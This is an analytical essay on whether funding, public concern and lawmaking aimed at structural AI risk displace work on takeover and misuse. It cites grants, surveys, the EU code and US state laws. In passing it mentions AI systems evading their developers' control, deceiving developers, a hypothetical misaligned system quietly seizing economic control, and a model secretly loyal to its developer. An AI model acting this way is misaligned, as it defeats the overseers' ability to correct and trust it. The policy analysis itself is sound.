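The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by the online grant-making platform Manifund, gives figures for 13 funders. Eight of them gave money in 2025 and have estimates for both 2025 and 2026. Their combined giving is expected to rise from about $566 million to $1.44 billion, and four of them account for most of it.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Scope of the 2026 figure |
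|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Catastrophic risks generally |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | AI safety |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | AI misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems and other causes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Mostly existential risk from AI |

These totals are approximate. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has a billion-dollar budget that also covers causes other than AI, and Manifund warns that some money appears twice because one funder gives through another. Even if only half of Coefficient's billion went to AI safety, the eight funders' total would rise by about 65%. This growth makes an outright fall in concrete-risk funding less likely, though it doesn't rule out displacement.

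Identifiable funding for structural work is small by comparison. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public grant round on AI-enabled power concentration, worth $4 million, though it said more money was available privately. The $4 million is about 1% of the $351 million that Coefficient committed in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, according to Manifund. Longview's 2026 call could add much more, since Longview expected typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year. Twenty grants of $1 million would total $20 million, a tenth of the $200 million Longview said it aimed to move in 2026.

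Grant databases are too unstable to show a shift of a few million dollars. The recorded 2025 total for one of Coefficient's funds fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks, which Manifund thinks happened because grants were re-dated or reclassified. That drop was three times the size of the Future of Life Institute's whole programme. The same database omits a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, which works on AI control, so shares of funding calculated from it would understate the money going to concrete risks.

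Some funders have nearly fixed budgets. The GTR AI Safety Fund, launched in September 2026, has €50 million to spend over three to seven years. It covers loss of control, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, power concentration and AI's gradual effects on human development. Unless the fund raises more, its grants for structural research leave less money for its other subjects, most of which are concrete risks.

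Projects also compete for money in small grant rounds. In a round run by Manifund's grantmaking.ai, reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, but the $1 million available paid for only 33 projects. Any structural project among the 33 took money that another applicant could have used. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance invited work on policy, law, international coordination and strategic analysis, so a project on AI ownership of assets could compete with one on testing for dangerous capabilities.

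Other funders support the two kinds of work separately. Longview Philanthropy told applicants to focus on power concentration "rather than adjacent issues like AI safety", so an alignment proposal would have done badly in that round anyway. The OpenAI Foundation funds biological and cyber defences and model safety under one programme and, according to Manifund, is developing a separate programme on AI's economic effects. Other money comes from donors outside this group, such as the foundations funding the grants in the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*.

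Separate grant programmes can share a donor, so their money isn't necessarily separate. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is one of Coefficient's two main donors. He also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and he supports Lightcone Commons, a newer grant-making programme. If he had set a fixed annual budget for AI, grants from one programme would leave less for the others.

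At least some donors' budgets are flexible. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected to distribute $14–28 million in that round, which it divided into Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks. It expected $2–4 million to go to the Freedom Track, which received $31 million. Under a fixed budget, that would have left little or nothing for the other two tracks, but according to Manifund, the Main Track received $13.5 million and the Fairness Track $8 million. These figures don't establish how much other work structural research displaced, because the track names don't show which grants were structural, and the Main Track might have received more if the Freedom Track had received less.

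The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026 is weak evidence of diversion. The fund, which focused on existential risk, had been giving $5–6 million a year, but the public database shows $1.2 million for 2025. Its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, supports some structural work under "post-AGI governance", meaning how to govern a world with AI systems as capable as people. But its main focus still includes technical safety, and the departing managers partly blamed the closure on institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related projects. None of the funders in Manifund's digest reports closing an alignment programme to pay for a structural one.

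### A few unusually able people

Counting all researchers equally could hide a serious loss. Suppose that 10 of the 100 structural researchers would each have achieved as much on concrete risks as ten average researchers, and that the other 90 would have been average. The concrete-risk field would then have lost the equivalent of 190 people out of 1,190, or 16% instead of the 9% given by a headcount.

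Senior people are probably the hardest to replace. A review of hiring needs in AI safety found that training programmes supply plenty of young technical researchers, but that the field lacks experienced ones to supervise them. If a supervisor moves to structural work, several junior researchers may lose the chance to do useful work.

Having spare applicants doesn't always make up for the loss of a researcher, even at junior level. The Corrigibility Research Fund, for example, funded eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. If many of those it rejected were nearly as good as the winners, the field could easily replace a departing researcher, provided it had the money, but it couldn't if most were much weaker. The number of applicants doesn't show which is true.

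Funders could find out more easily than anyone else what work their grants displace. Longview, for example, could check a year later what the people it turned down for career funding had done instead. Successful applicants probably had better alternatives, so their displacement rate could be higher than this comparison suggests. The funder would also still have to judge how good the lost work would have been.

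## Evidence from public concern

Surveys and search records can also show whether worry about one AI danger displaces worry about another. Most of this evidence comes from a dispute about diversion in the opposite direction. In 2023, critics accused people who worried about extinction of distracting everyone from the harms AI was already causing.

### The distraction dispute of 2023

Public interest in the risk of extinction from AI rose quickly in spring 2023. In March, OpenAI released GPT-4, and the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training the most powerful models. In May, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the technology. At the end of the month, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Leading researchers and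 executives signed it.

Critics replied within weeks. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said a "ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problem regulators needed to solve. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, later said that putting hypothetical harms first moved money and legislators' attention away from existing ones. An editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay answering the editorial, notes that a week later the Washington Post featured critics who complained of an obsession with one kind of catastrophe.

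Few of the critics explained how the distraction was supposed to work. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues in Noema that July, was an exception. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose what to support. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public discussion tends to converge on a few subjects. And rules written for one danger may suit another badly. For example, limits on publishing AI models might help prevent a rogue superintelligence but make AI companies less transparent and protect monopolies.

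They objected to making the prevention of extinction a global priority. They pointed out that society spends little on deflecting asteroids because a major effort would take resources from more pressing problems. But they didn't want research on extinction to stop, and thought some of it, such as work on detecting manipulative AI behaviour, would be useful immediately.

Attention is finite, so when a new subject gains it, another must lose it, but that doesn't determine which one. Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, pointed out that attention to extinction risk from AI might come at the expense of subjects unrelated to AI. Concern about extinction might also make people more interested in AI's other harms.

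Richards and colleagues also claimed that prioritising existential risk may impair work on known harms, but that prioritising known harms doesn't impair work on existential risk. Their examples of known harms included automation's effects on workers, the concentration of wealth and power, and authoritarian governments' use of AI. Much of that is structural risk, so they were in effect denying the diversion objection. They reasoned that a rogue AI could cause extinction only after passing a series of "checkpoints", such as a fully automated economy or autonomous weapons of mass destruction, and that people could intervene at each one.

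The LessWrong commenter who complained of siphoning claimed the reverse asymmetry. Another commenter there said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI takeover, has complained that smaller present-day issues derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. So each camp thinks that addressing its own priority would also address the other's, but neither has offered measurements to support this.

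### Three experiments with news headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the 2023 charge on members of the public in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The experiments had 10,800 participants in total, and nobody took part in more than one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

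Hoes and Gilardi had participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read only about existential threats from AI, another about immediate harms, and a third about benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style uniform, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated AI's "capability" to cause each outcome, but this measure mixed how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter. The second experiment therefore used separate ratings for how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. The third used all three measures.

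| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
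| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjustment for multiple testing matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. Even if all 69 effects were zero, about three would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

Existential headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they increased it. The exception was a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which narrowly missed statistical significance and didn't recur in the larger third experiment. The P value in that experiment implies that the effect was between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect is therefore still possible, but a large one looks unlikely. In the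 University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes states the finding more cautiously than the study's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

The participants who read only about immediate harms are more relevant to the diversion objection. If worry about nearer and more diffuse problems displaces worry about takeover, these participants should have rated existential risk lower than the control group did. Hoes and Gilardi were testing the opposite claim and don't estimate this effect in their article. They report the ratings only as group averages in a chart of the third experiment. The commenter who complained of siphoning rightly said that Hoes and Gilardi's main result can't simply be reversed. But the data and code are public, so anyone could estimate the missing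 effect.

Even a clear estimate would be indirect evidence, because the immediate harms in these experiments are stand-ins for structural risk. A biased hiring system has an identifiable maker and a fault that an engineer can test for, so it is more like an accident than a structural risk. Job loss is closer to structural risk, since gradual disempowerment starts with AI replacing people's labour. But reading that AI may take their jobs doesn't tell people that governments could stop needing their taxes or consent. Kulveit and colleagues also present disempowerment as an existential catastrophe, so participants might have grouped it with takeover rather than job loss.

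The rating scales also let participants give ten out of ten to bias, unemployment and extinction alike, without lowering one rating to raise another. A funder dividing a budget has to give less to one problem to give more to another.

Participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones but rated the two about equal in impact. Mowshowitz warned against concluding from this that people care less about extinction, since anyone should rate harms that are already happening as more likely.

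### Searches, followers and grants

In late 2023, before these experiments, Grunewald looked for signs of distraction in people's behaviour. He gathered five kinds of evidence and called each weak on its own. He disclosed that he was closer to the existential-risk camp than to its critics.

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as larger dangers, and Buolamwini called it comprehensive. The British government's AI Safety Summit that November focused more on existential risk, and three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to it. Grunewald counted this as some evidence that existential risk was crowding out other concerns, but he thought an international summit had good reason to focus on dangers that are necessarily global.

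Next he used Google searches from January 2022 onwards to estimate how much interest in existential risk from AI changed interest in 14 related topics, organisations and people, allowing for general interest in AI. He measured the effects in standard deviations, which reflect how much each search series normally varies. Only four of the 14 effects were distinguishable from zero, two falls and two rises. The table shows those four and the effect on algorithmic bias.

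| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | 95% interval | Change after the spring of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender, a critic of AI hype | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |

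Grunewald named copyright as the only present harm that talk of extinction might have drawn attention away from, and he thought even that result uninformative because people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. His figures also show a small loss for "AI ethics". But searches for both terms rose strongly over the period, so if talk of extinction did hold them back, something else more than made up for it.

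These estimates are reliable only if nothing outside the model affects both kinds of search, and Grunewald said this assumption was false. For example, a televised debate between Bender and someone who fears extinction would lead viewers to search for both subjects, and the model would treat the interest in Bender as an effect of the interest in extinction. As a check, he tested whether interest in existential risk raised interest in five people known for warning about it. It did for four of them, by 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations, but the estimate for Paul Christiano was −0.1.

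His third measure was the number of Twitter followers of people who focus on present harms. These people gained followers at least as quickly during and after the spring as before it. Whittaker, Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan each gained followers suddenly around that time.

The fourth was funding. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year, up from $114,000 a year under its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by Timnit Gebru, rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. In November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Grunewald cautioned that foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so a change in priorities might not have shown up in the grants yet. He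 also didn't know whether the MacArthur Foundation had made its 2023 grants before or after the spring.

Finally, Grunewald considered a comparison with environmentalism, where people who warn of climate catastrophe are seldom accused of distracting from habitat loss. He wasn't sure this showed that there was no distraction. He thought the complaint was rare mainly because few people care about present environmental harms but not future ones. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, so perhaps the complaint should be more common. In an interview that Grunewald cites, Santosh Harish said he didn't think climate change had been a distraction, because rich countries took it up after getting air pollution under control and poor countries never forgot about air pollution.

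Grunewald concluded that there was some reason to think discussion of existential risk had not yet taken attention or resources from present harms. He had also come to think the question unimportant, because people who object to talk of extinction mostly think the danger is unreal or unknowable. He expected the dispute over distraction to end if they came to agree with the other side about the size of the danger.

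Evidence about public concern doesn't settle the attention-diversion objection to structural research. Even if Davidson and Kulveit agreed on every probability, they could still not know whether a new institute for structural research would hire economists or alignment researchers. Grunewald's data also come from a period when interest in nearly everything to do with AI was growing, so they can't show what happens when a field stops growing and its members have to compete for the resources available.

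### A critic changes his mind

When the Zurich experiments were published, Narayanan, who had argued that existential risk was a distraction, said he had been wrong. He added that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier and had said so in talks and podcasts.

He distinguished two versions of the distraction argument, one about individual opinions, which the experiments measured, and one about coalitions of advocates competing to influence public policy. He thought events had not supported the second version either. He saw many cases since Biden's executive order in which the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions had benefited from each other, although they were generally unwilling to work together.

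His admission carries some weight because it contradicted a position he had defended in public. But it was an overall judgement, and he didn't estimate what either coalition would have achieved alone. Two coalitions can also help each other get a broad executive order and then compete over which parts of it officials carry out.

Mowshowitz drew nearly the opposite lesson from American politics. He thought campaigns about AI ethics had "poisoned the well" for existential risk, because the word "safety" had become so unpopular with the Trump administration and many in Congress that people who warned of extinction struggled to be heard. If he is right, AI ethics campaigns have hurt work on takeover. But this was his impression of Washington, and it was about AI ethics. Campaigns against AI-enabled coups or for human control of the economy might not provoke the same hostility.

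### Which warnings move people

Surveys can also force people to choose. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages covered jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

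Jobs scored highest, and children also scored high. Weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, inequality and mental health scored lower, and existential risk scored lowest overall. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method can't show displacement, because it forces participants to pick one message over the others. When a participant chooses a message about jobs as the most compelling, that choice counts against the other three messages on the screen, even if the participant finds all four alarming. The Zurich experiments had the opposite limitation, since participants could worry about everything without having to choose.

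Neither concrete nor structural risks consistently scored higher, either. Of the two concrete themes, misuse did noticeably better than existential risk. Of the two themes closest to structural risk, jobs and inequality, one came first and the other was among the weakest. The scores are therefore of little use to a campaigner who wants to warn people about losing their influence over the state.

Trippenbach and colleagues, most of whom work in advocacy and communications, recommend talking to the public about everyday concerns instead of extinction. A campaign with a fixed advertising budget that followed this advice would run fewer advertisements about takeover, which is a kind of displacement. But Trippenbach and colleagues expect a positive spillover to takeover work in the end, because people worried about their jobs or their children would make AI a bigger political issue and create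 demand for rules that also reduce larger risks.

The test did not measure whether concern about jobs leads to concern about risks such as models deceiving their developers, and this argument depends on that link. Someone moved by a message about jobs might demand retraining or a tax on automation and not care about deception. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the danger to political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

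It is also unclear whether AI warnings compete mainly with one another. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. A new AI concern could therefore draw most of its attention from subjects unrelated to AI.

### Worry and attention in climate research

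Psychologists have studied this kind of competition for longer in connection with climate change. Their "finite pool of worry" hypothesis holds that people can worry only so much, so a new threat lowers their concern about older ones. A rival hypothesis, which *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes as affect generalisation, predicts that worry spreads from one threat to others. COVID-19 let researchers test both because it introduced a major new worry within weeks.

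In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four questions about how serious climate change was, the average answer didn't change significantly. On the fourth, about the danger to respondents and their families, it fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, a very small effect. After three months of lockdown, 55% still thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world than COVID-19, and 33% thought the reverse.

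Public discussion changed much more. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million British tweets. The share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. Tweets containing "covid" made up about 1.5% of the total, too few to have halved the climate share just by increasing the number of tweets. People seem to have talked less about the climate while staying just as worried about it.

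In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) also found that as attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not fall. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but found limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

However, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, cites studies in which worry about the climate did fall during the pandemic or during armed conflicts. Earlier work found that the 2008 recession also reduced concern about climate change. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may since have become a permanent part of many people's pool of worry. They also note that the climate strikes and wildfires between their two surveys could have offset any drop in concern caused by the pandemic.

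If familiarity makes a concern harder to displace, concern about AI takeover is easier to displace than concern about climate change, because far fewer people have a settled opinion about takeover. But the pandemic is an extreme comparison. In the British data, "covid" appeared in more than 20 times as many tweets as "climate" during those months. Structural risk is far less prominent relative to takeover, so it probably couldn't displace takeover from public discussion to the same extent, even if attention to one came at the expense of the other.

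### Researchers, funders and officials

The climate studies suggest that people's attention can be limited even when their worry is not, so findings that people can worry about several AI dangers at once are less reassuring than they seem. For example, an alignment researcher who left for a structural-risk institute might remain just as afraid of takeover while spending less time on alignment.

Public opinion may affect who enters the field, since a student who reads about extinction or unemployment could decide to study AI risk. None of these surveys followed anyone long enough to find out whether this happens. They recorded participants' reactions to a few sentences, whereas researchers and grant officers may spend months on a decision and know far more about the subject than a typical participant does.

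Someone could adapt the Zurich design for funders. Half of a group of grant officers would read a case for structural research, the other half would read nothing, and everyone would then divide an imaginary $10 million between AI risks and other causes. If reading the case added $1 million to structural research on average, and $200,000 of that came from work on takeover and misuse, the displacement rate would be 0.2. Imaginary money is easier to give away than real money, but the experiment would at least measure the choice that the objection is about.

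Officials have more reason than researchers or funders to follow public opinion, because voters can remove the politicians they answer to. But Trippenbach and colleagues note that when an issue is low on the public's list of priorities, officials, lobbyists and institutions largely decide what happens. Swoboda and colleagues likewise accept that technology executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation, which they can do in private meetings without changing anyone's mind about extinction. While AI remains a minor issue for most voters, the bills and rules officials produce are better evidence of how they divide their time than surveys of the public.

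## Evidence from laws, institutes and company policies

Laws and official codes record what policymakers agreed on after dividing up their time. Legislators can mention a danger in a preamble, which obliges nobody to act, or in a definition, which determines what the rest of the law covers. If they attach a duty to it, such as testing a model or reporting an incident, companies and officials have to spend time on it. If structural risk had taken policymakers' attention from takeover and misuse, one would expect some duties to address structural risk, and perhaps weaker duties on the other two dangers.

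### What the European code requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on companies whose general-purpose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies can meet these obligations. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the law.

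Companies that sign the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, which means deliberately distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers. Loss of control is the code's version of takeover risk. The other three mostly involve misuse, although large-scale manipulation could also damage democratic institutions.

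Concentration of power, economic security and democratic processes appear only in a longer list of examples. Companies must draw on this list when they consider what other risks their model might pose, but they can conclude that none of them qualifies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise interprets the code to mean that companies must always assess the four specified risks and are expected to identify any others themselves.

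For each risk that qualifies, the company has to write scenarios, gather outside information, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Suppose a company has 80 days of evaluators' time and spends 20 on each of the four compulsory risks. If regulators added a structural risk and the company hired nobody, each risk would get 16 days. The code requires adequate staffing, so the company ought to hire more people, but it might hire them from other work on takeover or misuse. Displacement could plausibly happen this way, but only if structural risk were compulsory, which it is not.

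A structural risk could still qualify, but only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, significantly affects the European market and can spread widely. Gradual disempowerment might meet all three conditions, since it depends on AI systems that outperform people and are used throughout the economy. Under the code, companies should also consider whether a risk would be hard to reverse or could set off other risks, and both are true of disempowerment.

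These assessments are limited because each company assesses the risks from its own model. If rivals would soon sell similar systems, one company could truthfully report that withdrawing its model would change little. Zwetsloot and Dafoe treated almost the same fact as a sign that a cause is structural. The code's definition of loss of control has a similar limit, because it concerns people's ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. A country might be able to shut down any one of its AI systems and still be unable to manage without them.

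The compulsory assessments cover some structural conditions indirectly. The code's list of possible sources of risk includes the number of people who use a model, how much human oversight it has and how it interacts with other AI systems. A company assessing loss of control therefore has a reason to use structural research on dependence and competition between AI systems.

### Three American state laws

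California enacted a law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, in September 2025. Its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy in an archive of AI legislation, name catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", with hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. Legislators then defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that does at least one of three things:

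- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition determines what companies have to do. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company evades its overseers. They must also report serious incidents, which can include cases where nobody has been hurt, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

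New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect in January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same three-part definition as California's law. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison of the two states by the law firm Morrison Foerster, confirms this. Under the New York act, developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

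Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, repeats the definition with no findings before it.

| Text | Takeover | Misuse | Structural harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Compulsory assessment of loss of control | Compulsory assessment of weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation | Examples to consider, with a full assessment only if the company decides that a risk qualifies |
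| California SB 53 | Findings, definition and duties | Findings, definition and duties | Absent from the definition and from developers' duties |
| New York RAISE Act | Definition and duties | Definition and duties | Absent from the definition and from developers' duties |
| Illinois SB 315 | Definition and duties | Definition and duties | Absent from the definition and from developers' duties |

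The wording of the state laws excludes most structural harm, even when the harm is large. For example, the misaligned system discussed earlier manages investment funds and gradually gains control of much of the economy without committing a crime, attacking anyone or causing a single incident that could be reported. Its rivals' shareholders might lose billions, but New York doesn't count a fall in the value of shares as damage to property. The developer would have a duty to act only if the system evaded someone's control, which may not happen if its clients are happy with what it does.

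The definitions in all three states also mostly exclude power concentration. They exempt lawful activity by the federal government, so legally replacing soldiers with obedient robots would not count. A coup would be illegal, but the clause on violent crime applies only when no human is meaningfully supervising the AI, so it would probably not cover a general who personally directed a robot army. A model secretly loyal to its developer could fall within the definition, because it would be evading its user's control.

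New York's disclosure rules come closest to a structural duty. They require a privately held developer to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it. This could help researchers studying control of AI, but it doesn't limit what those owners may do.

These three laws are not independent evidence. New York amended its law to match California's, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois act as modelled in significant part on the other two. If California's legislators had left out structural harm for some local reason, the other states could have copied the omission without considering it. The European code is better evidence, because different people wrote it under a different law, and the only risks it made compulsory were also concrete ones, broadly understood.

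### The European code through its drafts

The drafts of the European code allow a more direct test because the compulsory list of risks changed during the debate over it. If structural and concrete risks compete for space, duties on concrete risks should weaken when drafters add diffuse harms to the list and strengthen when they remove them.

The first draft of the GPAI code of practice, from November 2024, listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the automated use of models for AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination (DLA Piper, 2024). Companies had to base their assessments on this list, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI code of practice*.

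Discrimination is only a rough stand-in for structural risk, as it was in the Zurich experiments. But it provides the best available test because it was the most diffuse harm on the list. Large-scale discrimination builds up through many ordinary decisions and has no single culprit.

Some organisations wanted the list to give more weight to such harms. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, complained that the draft neglected current, well-evidenced risks to fundamental rights in favour of theoretical safety risks (CDT, 2024). This complaint reversed the diversion charge by treating loss of control and similar dangers as the distraction.

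By the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters had instead cut the compulsory list to the four risks in the final code and put discrimination and privacy on an optional list. CDT objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that companies now had little reason to examine those two risks.

Some duties on the compulsory risks became stronger at the same time. Companies had to identify an unacceptable level for each of these risks and explain how they would decide not to release a model if their safeguards were inadequate. The drafters also strengthened the requirement for independent outside assessments, starting before release. Someone who thinks attention to some risks crowds out others could cite this as support, since discrimination left the list while duties on the remaining risks grew.

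But the same draft weakened other safeguards. CDT noted that the previous version had encouraged companies to publish their safety documents, whereas the new one required publication only where necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. *EU AI Act* (2025), a commentary by Hugging Face, which hosts openly shared AI models, said the draft also discouraged companies from sharing their evaluations. Outside researchers use such information to study loss of control and misuse as well as discrimination. Removing discrimination therefore didn't strengthen all the duties on concrete risks.

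The drafters' stated reasons also had little to do with limited time. They had interpreted systemic risk as risk from the special capabilities of the most advanced models, and they thought other laws dealt better with the risks they made optional. CDT disputed both points. It cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but became more prejudiced against it, so greater capability could make discrimination worse. It also argued that the other laws had gaps. For example, the Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

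The second reason may weaken the diversion objection, because if competition authorities deal with concentrated economic power while the EU's AI Office deals with loss of control, attention to one needn't reduce attention to the other. But CDT's criticism applies here too, since a danger assigned to another law may end up with nobody working on it. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms, covers only designated "gatekeepers", and some AI developers are not among them.

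Hugging Face wanted an even shorter compulsory list. It considered cyberattacks a concrete risk that developers could measure. But it called loss of control closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard, and doubted that anyone could assess biological weapons or manipulation rigorously enough. It suggested moving these last three risks to the optional list, at least until a review two years later, and wanted companies to focus on more immediate concerns. It also thought the draft gave too little priority to transparency and copyright.

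Hugging Face also made a structural argument. It said compulsory assessments could concentrate the technology in fewer companies, because small developers can't afford to prove that they have dealt with such ill-defined risks. The drafters had replied to similar worries by predicting that the rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but Hugging Face expected small teams to build highly capable models too.

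This is the closest the case comes to what the diversion objection predicts. Hugging Face cited concerns about concentration, among other reasons, when it asked regulators to relax duties on takeover and biological weapons. If it had succeeded, a structural concern would have helped weaken protection against concrete risks, but the final code kept all three on the compulsory list. Hugging Face was also defending its own way of developing AI, and its commentary was not structural risk research. The episode therefore shows how such an argument could do harm, but not that structural researchers have done any.

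CDT had complained that the third draft omitted environmental harm. The final code added the environment to its optional examples of risks to consider, without shortening the compulsory list. But an optional example takes little effort to add, so this is weak evidence about what would happen if drafters made a diffuse harm compulsory.

Automated AI research was the other item removed from the original six, but the drafters mostly merged it into loss of control. The final definition of loss of control includes models that autonomously create or improve other AI systems, and the list of risk sources includes the ability to automate AI research. Simply counting the items would therefore overstate the loss of concrete risks.

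Drafts are limited evidence because parts left unchanged may not have been dealt with yet, as the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) warns. The amount of attention was also not fixed, since the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society groups and for companies that build on these models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But running those workshops would itself take people's time, and nobody has published figures on how the drafters divided their hours.

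### An audit lost in California and gained in Illinois

SB 53 also lost an audit requirement as it passed through the legislature. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a page that tracks the bill, show that an earlier version would have required annual audits by an independent third party from 2030. Losing this requirement was a setback for anyone worried about takeover or misuse, because audits are one of the few ways outsiders can check whether a company follows its own safety plan.

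Attention to structural risk could explain the audit's removal only if a structural measure benefited from it. The only such measure in the bill is CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster that would give researchers and others an alternative to the big companies' machines, and so might slightly reduce the concentration of power. CalCompute was in the bill both before and after the audit was removed, and the summaries describe it in the same words. Nothing in the bill's history suggests that legislators gave up the audit to save CalCompute, though it is possible.

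Other changes narrowed the bill. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee lists tighter definitions, lighter reporting for smaller developers, and limits on some incident categories so that they cover only events that actually cause harm. None of these changes added a duty on jobs or human influence. The legislators did add a requirement that large developers regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

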